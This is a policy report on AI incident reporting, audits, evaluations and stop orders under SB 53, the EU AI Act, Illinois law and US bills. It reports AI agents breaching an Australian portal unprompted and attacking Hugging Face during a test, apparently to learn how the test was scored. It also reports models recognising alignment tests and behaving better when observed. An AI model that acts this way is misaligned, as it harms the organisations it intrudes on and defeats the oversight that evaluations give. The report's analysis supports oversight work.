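A California report would also have gone to the wrong government. Under SB 53, reports go to California officials, who may pass them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. The law does not mention foreign governments or the organisation whose computers were attacked. New York's office may forward reports to "other governmental entities", which is a broader category, but forwarding is also optional there.

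OpenAI wrote to the agency it had harmed, but used a public address for tips about security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* quotes the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, as saying staff checked the inbox only once a day. They opened the email the next afternoon, but it took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, tell the country's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. A staffer in Gallagher's office suggested contacting the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised".

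The officials had rated the breach as low in impact, which is defensible if they judged only the data. They would have needed different expertise to see why it mattered that an agent had done this unprompted. A head of government who wants useful reports has to decide where they go and who must hear about them within a day, and could do so before any law passes.

Governments may also want to keep reports quiet. On 18 September the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". The emails became public only because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, understandably, because an account of a security flaw can help the next attacker. The exemption could end once the flaw is fixed, but SB 53 sets no such time limit, and the public will get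 only an anonymized yearly summary.

OpenAI's own promises would not have filled the gap. On 16 September, six days after its email, it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incidents but not this one. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". A company has good reasons to delay telling the public while a victim repairs a server, but the victim needs to know at once. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

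The report had consequences even though it was late and badly addressed. Australia set up a taskforce to examine its reporting and enforcement laws and whether OpenAI had committed an offence, though government sources thought an offence unlikely, according to an ABC account relayed by The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. It had already wanted such a law, but the breach gave it a concrete case for stricter reporting rules and for holding developers responsible for what their agents do. No one can publicly show that the reports collected under Order 14110 had as much effect.

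### Employees who know first

An employee is sometimes the only person who can tell a government that a company has failed to report. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share complaints every quarter with all directors except those a complaint accuses. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This last rule is valuable because employers can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

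SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations. If someone on OpenAI's security team had wanted to warn the Australian government on 12 August, this protection would not have covered a message to Services Australia, which is neither the attorney general nor a US federal authority. It might not have covered a message to the attorney general either, because the employee would have needed reasonable grounds to think that the breach revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Adding affected governments to the list of recipients would fix the first problem, and broadening the definition of an incident would help with the second.

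### What a year of SB 53 has shown

When Ziosi and colleagues published their report in November 2026, they could point to a year in which models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. These incidents are good evidence that the dangers California wanted companies to report are real. They are weaker evidence about the law's effect, because much of what the public knows about them came from companies' own announcements, journalists and the organisations attacked. Wiener said in February that it was too early to judge the act. The first official summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and until then it will be hard to tell whether companies report much that they would not have disclosed anyway.

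Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort urgent incidents from trivial ones. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces the next AI. Some of the report's contributors now have a direct interest in these decisions. One has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to submit them.

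Recursive self-improvement would strain the rules for internal use most. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to outsiders, so a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers publishes no transparency report about it. Incident reports still cover such models, frameworks have to address them, and large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using them internally. But a developer can choose a reasonable schedule slower than every three months, and a good deal could happen between two summaries if models begin to design their successors.

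Newsom's recommendations include wider incident reporting, and Congress may also act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require disclosures about recursive self-improvement. Her new version would override only weaker state laws. Trump, by contrast, has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York acts could be prime targets. Both acts already let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead if the state finds it at least roughly as strict. A federal standard could therefore spare companies duplicate paperwork while keeping the government informed, but striking down the state laws first would let companies decide for themselves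 what to report until a federal standard took effect.

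## Required evaluations and outside audits

Even an honest safety report covers only what the developer chose to look for. A legislature that wants to know more can require particular tests, let outsiders run them, or have outsiders check whether the developer keeps its promises. Politicians tend to call all of this "auditing", though each method provides different information.

An evaluation tests a model, for instance to see whether it can help someone make a pathogen. An audit checks whether a company ran the tests it promised, guarded its model weights and followed its own rules about release. A company can pass an audit with a dangerous model if those rules are vague enough to allow release after an alarming result on a weapons test. A careless company would fail even if its model were harmless.

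Who does the testing also matters. Developers know their models best and can test them months before anyone else sees them, but a bad result costs them money. Private bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, have no model to sell. Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and don't depend on fees from developers. But neither can test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or the law requires access.

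### A cyber test from start to finish

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI published the test's design and results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Testers have to start from a specific danger, because nobody can test for "cyber risk" in general. In this case, the danger was that a model could break into an organisation's network and take it over by itself, a task that would take skilled people days.

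AISI then needed tasks that resemble real cyberattacks. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a hidden "flag". These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack strings together dozens of steps, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the kind of computers that run industrial machinery.

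The conditions of a test determine what the result means. AISI told Mythos to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The result therefore shows what the model can do when someone asks, but it is little evidence of whether the model would attack anything unprompted. Testers should leave a model's safeguards on to learn what a customer could do with it, but they need a version without safeguards to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights.

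The results below include a May retest of a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's blog post about the retest.

| Test | Model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | Mythos Preview, April | 5 | 73% average success |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | No complete takeover; 16 of 32 steps on average |
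| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 10 | 3 complete takeovers; 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May version | 10 | 6 complete takeovers |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May version | 10 | 3 complete takeovers |

No model had completed any of the expert capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, so a 73% success rate a year later is a large change. The rates on the simulated networks are much less precise, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). The rise from three successes to six could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 between them, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. The takeovers of Cooling Tower, which the April version never completed, are probably better evidence of progress.

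The exact success rate hardly matters to someone defending a network, because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of getting in at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network, however, the first failure might set off an alarm, and AISI's test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also expected Mythos to do better with more than 100 million tokens, so the results may underestimate the model's abilities.

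The last step is to decide what should change in response to the result. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs. Anthropic had already held the model back from general release. But no law required anyone to act on the finding that Mythos had taken over the network three times. A mandate would be more useful if it set out in advance what must follow such a result, for instance that the developer must give power companies and hospitals access to the model 30 days before it goes on sale.

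### What the law requires now

Europe and Illinois have made some form of checking compulsory. California has so far regulated the people who might do it.

| Law | Who checks | What they check | Start | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | The model and its risks | August 2025; Commission's powers from August 2026 | Yes, for the developer |
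| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | The company's compliance | January 2028 | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 | Verifiers approved by the state | AI models and systems | State criteria due by January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Compliance, mostly | January 2029 | Only the registration |

Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model counts as a "systemic risk" must do the first evaluation, which includes trying to make the model misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. The Commission's AI Office can then check the work. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the office can demand documents, evaluate the model or have experts do so, and require the developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson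 Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is clever, because a company that could read the logs would learn the test questions and could train its next model on them. In an emergency, if the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

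The Commission does not have to use these strong powers on every model. Christoph says the AI Office evaluates a model when the documents are not enough or when its scientific panel raises an alert. A model can therefore go on sale in Europe without any official having tested it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the preferred first tool, with the formal powers in reserve. Starting with dialogue is sensible when a company is cooperative, and most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's code of practice. The preference for dialogue may also reflect a shortage of staff. In May, Christoph called the AI Office significantly underresourced and cited a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

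Illinois was the first American state to require audits, and the vote was not close. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must:

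- have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models;
- have no financial interest in the developer, which may pay for the audit but not make the fee depend on the result;
- see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes;
- report any material departures from the rules, and assess the company's internal controls.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at New York's level, far below the European fines.

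An Illinois auditor checks compliance with only one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports and the company's statements about risk. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor would examine it only as far as the company's own framework deals with incidents. The act gives the auditor a right to "materials" but no explicit right to test the model. An auditor could find that a company had followed every rule in a weak framework, and the company could then advertise a clean audit.

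California took a different route in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills about auditors. One of them, SB 813 (reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), gives the state until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will approve "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. Developers don't have to use these organizations, but they have an incentive to, because a completed audit is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible".

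CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law, which bars unregistered people from conducting covered AI audits as of 2029 and lets the public report misconduct by auditors. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work at a laboratory can give it a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

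### When the model knows it is a test

All of these laws assume that a competent examiner can find out what they need to know. That assumption is getting weaker for tests of behaviour. Alignment tests, for example, check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning showed that it recognised such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that models misbehave less when they recognise an alignment test.

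The effect on a result is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *m* of ordinary situations, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *a* of tests. The testers will measure

*m*(1 − *a*).

If *m* is 10%, they measure 9.8% when the model recognises 2% of tests and 7.9% when it recognises 20.6%, so they would still see the problem. If the model recognised 95% of tests, they would measure 0.5% and might well approve it. Behavioural tests are therefore still useful at the 2025 rates, but a few more years of the same trend could make them useless.

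The trend is also becoming harder to follow. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an August study in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models identical tasks but changed who they appeared to be talking to. On average, the models were slightly more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI laboratories. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer ones no longer do, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

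Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, proposes sampling what a model does when it has no sign that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and a regulator could require both records of ordinary use, which show how a model behaves when nothing suggests a test, and staged tests, which cover situations too dangerous to wait for.

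AISI's cyber tests are less exposed to this problem because they measure ability. A model cannot fake taking over a network, but it could fail on purpose, so a failure is less trustworthy than a success.

### Tests that models outgrow

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It put an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". A leader can tell from this result that the model is very capable, but the same tasks can't reliably show whether the next model is twice as capable or only slightly better.

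AISI has a similar problem. It said in April that simulated networks without defences would stop being hard enough to tell the best models apart, and a month later the newer Mythos completed both of AISI's simulations. A law that named one of them, "The Last Ones", as its official test would have been outdated almost immediately. It is better for a statute to name the danger and let an agency choose the test.

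Annual checks also leave long gaps. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 revised this to 4.7 months. Between annual audits, capabilities would grow 2.8-fold at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the later rate, though it was unclear whether the change would last. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), some proposals in Congress would require continuous independent evaluation instead.

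Even a perfectly good test has trouble proving a negative. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate *p* that still fits the results, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If Mythos had failed all ten attempts on The Last Ones, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, AISI would have needed about 300 failures in a row, at up to 100 million tokens each. Even then, the limit would apply only to the methods the testers tried, and someone with a better way of prompting the model might succeed quickly.

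### Who does the checking and who pays

Few people can do these evaluations and audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check what that person did. AI laboratories compete for the same experts. Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois requirements to shrink the pool of candidates significantly at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit or may not be independent enough. Christoph calls the pool of evaluators who could test a frontier model for the EU even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Ziosi and colleagues think California's law will work only if the state strengthens its supply of evaluators.

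Existing auditors will usually get their fees from the companies they audit. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, but auditors still have an incentive to be lenient because a company can replace a strict auditor with a gentler one the next year.

Good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from a very different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The experiment instead gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and whose readings were occasionally checked by repeat measurements. Under the old system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit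 when it was higher. The assigned auditors were far more truthful, and their factories cut their pollution. Illinois could copy this by collecting the fees itself and assigning the auditors. Random assignment would work less well with only three or four qualified audit firms, and repeat measurements are harder when no one agrees on the right instrument. But neither problem is a reason to let companies pick their own auditor.

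### Tests that escaped

Some tests caused the kind of harm they were supposed to warn about. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to a METR investigation published in August. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, going back to April.

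These incidents support testing, because it is better to learn what such agents do before millions of people can use them. They also show that a mandate could increase risk, because a law that makes every developer run dangerous tests, through contractors who are new to the work, will create more chances for a model to escape. The law should therefore require that someone other than the developer check the isolation, that a person who can stop the run watch it, and that anyone whose systems the model reaches be warned immediately. If the Commission tells a developer to switch off the logs, its own evaluators must keep a record good enough to catch an escape.

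### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay of 12 September 2026 that called for the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei proposed addressing several of these problems by placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and would be free to publish their findings. They could examine models during training, when waiting for a pre-release test would be too late, and compare a model's test results with records of its behavior in everyday use. They might also notice when a company stops keeping a promise.

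Chiodo told Krywko that Amodei's idea was "extremely naive". He agrees that auditors need access to people more than documents, since a million files are as useless as none. But he fears that evaluators with a desk and a badge will go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Bank regulators who station examiners inside large banks face the same danger, and they rotate the examiners partly for this reason. AI evaluators could rotate too, if there were enough of them.

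Chiodo and Edwards also object that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. However, the most alarming findings about a model will often also be security-sensitive, and the company would decide whether that justified removing them. A government could solve much of this problem by giving the evaluators a legal right to send the full report to an official with a security clearance. The public would still see the redacted report, but Anthropic would no longer decide alone who sees the rest.

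Government employees could also do the testing themselves. AISI's work on Mythos shows that a public body can quickly produce detailed results, including ones awkward for a developer. But no British statute gave AISI the right to test Mythos, so it relied on Anthropic's cooperation, and a company with something to hide could refuse. The Commission has the legal right to test models but too few staff. The strongest arrangement would combine legal powers like the Commission's with testers like AISI's, and no government yet has both.

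### Making the developer prove its case

Under a testing mandate, a developer can usually release its model once it has run the tests, unless an official can show that the model is too dangerous. Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must present a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Any gap in the evidence counts against the developer. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988.

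A developer that wants to release a model as capable as the Mythos preview might have to show that this will not lead to a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. AISI's results make the easiest argument, that the model is incapable of such an attack, hard to maintain, at least for weakly defended networks. The developer could argue instead that its safeguards will prevent misuse, because it sells only to customers it has checked, blocks dangerous requests and watches for attacks. A reviewer would then look for the weakest part of that argument, asking, for example, what happens if someone steals a customer's password, or how long outsiders spent trying to get past the blocks. If the developer can't answer such questions, it has not made its case.

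A developer might also argue that the model could do harm but reliably won't. Models' ability to recognise tests weakens this argument most, because a model may behave well only because it is being tested. A reviewer who takes this problem seriously should currently reject a safety case that depends on this argument alone.

A company can complete a safety case as paperwork without finding the real dangers. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the safety case contractors had prepared for the aircraft was full of errors and had missed the danger. A regulator with too few experts could approve an equally bad argument for an AI model, especially a long one. But a safety case would still give the regulator a claim to check, while a list of completed tests may not show what the company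 thinks they prove.

### What a mandate could promise

Klein's worry in 2023 was that completed audits would reassure people for no good reason. Governments can reduce that danger by being exact about what the checkers found. With today's methods, and with numbers that are partly invented, an honest statement to a head of government might read:

> Outside testers had access to this model for 30 days, with and without its safeguards. In 3 of 10 attempts, it took over a simulated network that had no defenders. We do not know how it would do against a well-defended one. In 300 attempts, the testers never got it to give complete instructions for a biological weapon, so their methods would probably work less than 1% of the time. It behaved well in tests of its honesty, but it may have recognised that some of them were tests. The company followed its published safety rules, with two exceptions.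 These findings apply to the version we tested, and the tests will need repeating in four months.

The sentence about the network is the most reliable part of the statement, because someone saw the model do what it describes. The other claims become less reliable as they move from what the model can do to how it will behave. A leader can act on the finding about the network immediately by warning the operators of poorly defended systems and delaying the release while they improve their defences. The good results justify only letting the release go ahead with continued monitoring, not relaxing the rules for the next model.

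This is enough to justify a mandate, especially since a company that expects outside scrutiny will probably take more care. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, and Nat Purser of the institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, governments should start while the tests still work reasonably well. A president who signed a mandate this month would not get such a statement on every new model for some time, because the government would first have to find people to write it.

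## Licences, stop orders and pauses

A testing law alone would not let a president keep a new model off the market, even after learning that it could take over a computer network. Members of Congress have proposed three powers that would. Under a licensing rule, a company may not release a model until an official approves it. A stop order halts one model, during training or after release. A pause halts work on every model above some threshold, even if no one has found a fault in it.

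Licences and stop orders differ most when officials do nothing. A new model that nobody reviews stays in the laboratory if it needs a licence, but goes on sale if the agency can only order a stop. A stop order also has to come early, especially for open models, because once a company has published a model's weights, thousands of people may hold copies that no order to the company can recall.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, lies somewhere in between. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release,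 but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That protects companies from slow reviews, but if the agency can finish ten reviews in 60 days and receives fifteen models, five may be released unreviewed.

### The bills on the table

Four larger proposals were circulating on 4 December 2026, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three that would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The fourth, from Sanders and Casar, would create a new department instead.

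| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) | Sen. Schiff (D) | Rep. Trahan (D) | Sen. Sanders (I) and Rep. Casar (D) |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced 3 December | Rewrite of a bill introduced in July | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| Regulator | New body in Commerce, with powers for CAISI | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
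| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | New department to write the safety rules |
| What stops a model | Failing federal standards, or a decision by the commerce secretary that it is too dangerous | Lack of approval | Emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July wording) | Pause on everything at or above 10²⁵ operations; permanent ban on superintelligence |

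The sponsors of SAFE published an outline on 19 November, in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a draft two weeks later. (Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name.) Trahan outlined her rewrite on the same day, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had not released the bill text. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author on the July version, has not signed on to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends in early January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his in the new Congress.

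SAFE is the most intrusive of the three Commerce bills. Its evaluators would test a model before internal use as well as before release, which matters if a laboratory keeps its best model for its own research. MONITOR would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's present practice into law, even though Trump's June order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, calls it a "visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

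The three bills would all leave stronger state laws in place, which is a recent change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators had in September, which combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Trahan's original bill would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, while her rewrite would override only weaker state requirements. California could therefore go ahead with the recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November. According to Random Lengths News, these include powers for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. A developer might then face stop orders from California as well as the federal government.

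### Making developers pay

SAFE would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If an agent broke into a company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the victim could sue the developer for the damage. Officials wouldn't have to predict anything, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to spend money on prevention and knows better than a regulator where to spend it.

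Liability provisions have been hard to pass. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for models that caused or materially enabled "critical harms". Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) found that the three main state bills of 2025, in California, New York and Michigan, all omitted that provision. Members of Congress have since revived the idea. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two other bills that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue, one from Senators Hawley and Murphy and one from Trahan, who kept it separate from FRONTIER.

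Lawsuits work best against harms that a company could afford to pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model causes $500 billion in damage. The developer can lose at most a fifth of that amount, so its incentive to take care is too small. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is therefore a good answer to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but a poor substitute for the power to order a stop in the cases that the AI safety community fears most.

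### Grounds for a stop order

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan (2026), the secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, which would let the secretary act before the investigation is complete. A company that ignored an order could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

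Requiring harm to be "imminent" suits small catastrophes, but may leave an official unable to act against an unlikely but enormous one. If a model earns its developer $10 billion a year, a 30-day halt costs about $820 million in sales, which can serve as a rough measure of the cost to society. A halt that would prevent $1 billion of damage is then worth ordering only if the damage is at least 82% likely. If it would prevent $100 billion, a 1% chance is enough, but few lawyers would call a 1% chance imminent.

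Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, is narrower still. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and the draft bars any other part of the government from suspending a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

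He has a point, because the Trump administration has already stopped two models without any of these laws. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and lifted them around the end of the month. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) took the incident as clear evidence that the country needs a federal framework. A statute could at least specify what an official must find before stopping a model and how long the stop may last.

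The June suspension also explains why a company might prefer to have a judge decide. Charlie Bullock of the same institute considers Anthropic's draft weaker than FRONTIER, but he also says, in remarks quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. The worry is plausible, since the administration had barred Anthropic from Pentagon work a few months earlier. A legislature could meet both concerns by letting the secretary stop a model for, say, seven days and requiring a judge's approval after that.

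Drafting errors can also defeat a stop power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model. A system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that would exclude a new model during the months when people know least about it, unless it counts as the same system as its predecessor.

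### SAFE's speed limit, and the wait for it

The most novel provision in any of these bills is in SAFE, which would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a frontier model. CAISI could also require set levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

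A bound on capabilities might limit a company's best model to one doubling of its time horizon a year. Like any test of capability, this could not be applied before training, and METR's current tasks can no longer measure the best models reliably. A bound on inputs, such as training compute, is easier to check in advance, but efficiency gains would let a company keep improving its models without using more compute. CAISI would probably need both kinds of bound, along with a rule about which research decisions a person must make. In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, the companies specify the bounds, so it matters a lot whether CAISI could reject bounds that are too loose.

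Under the draft, these powers would start late. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If a model's time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over that period by a factor of

2^(18/*d*).

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold (2^4.5) in 18 months. METR's figure for an early version of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and 23 times that is about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. A law that Congress wrote with day-long tasks in mind would therefore first apply to models that can do two-month projects. The growth would be about sixfold if each doubling took seven months, and 64-fold if it took three. Success on METR's tasks is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. But even sixfold growth would make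 a new agency's first standards look dated on the day they took effect.

The sponsors have a reason for the delay, since an agency has to hire people and write standards before it can enforce them. But some parts of the bill need less time than others. CAISI already tests models and could send a few evaluators into the largest companies within weeks. Otherwise, during the 18-month delay, the secretary could use the emergency power to halt a dangerous model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify it.

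### What "pacing" asks a government to do

The idea of limiting the pace of AI development comes largely from the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement left open when anyone should use these tools.

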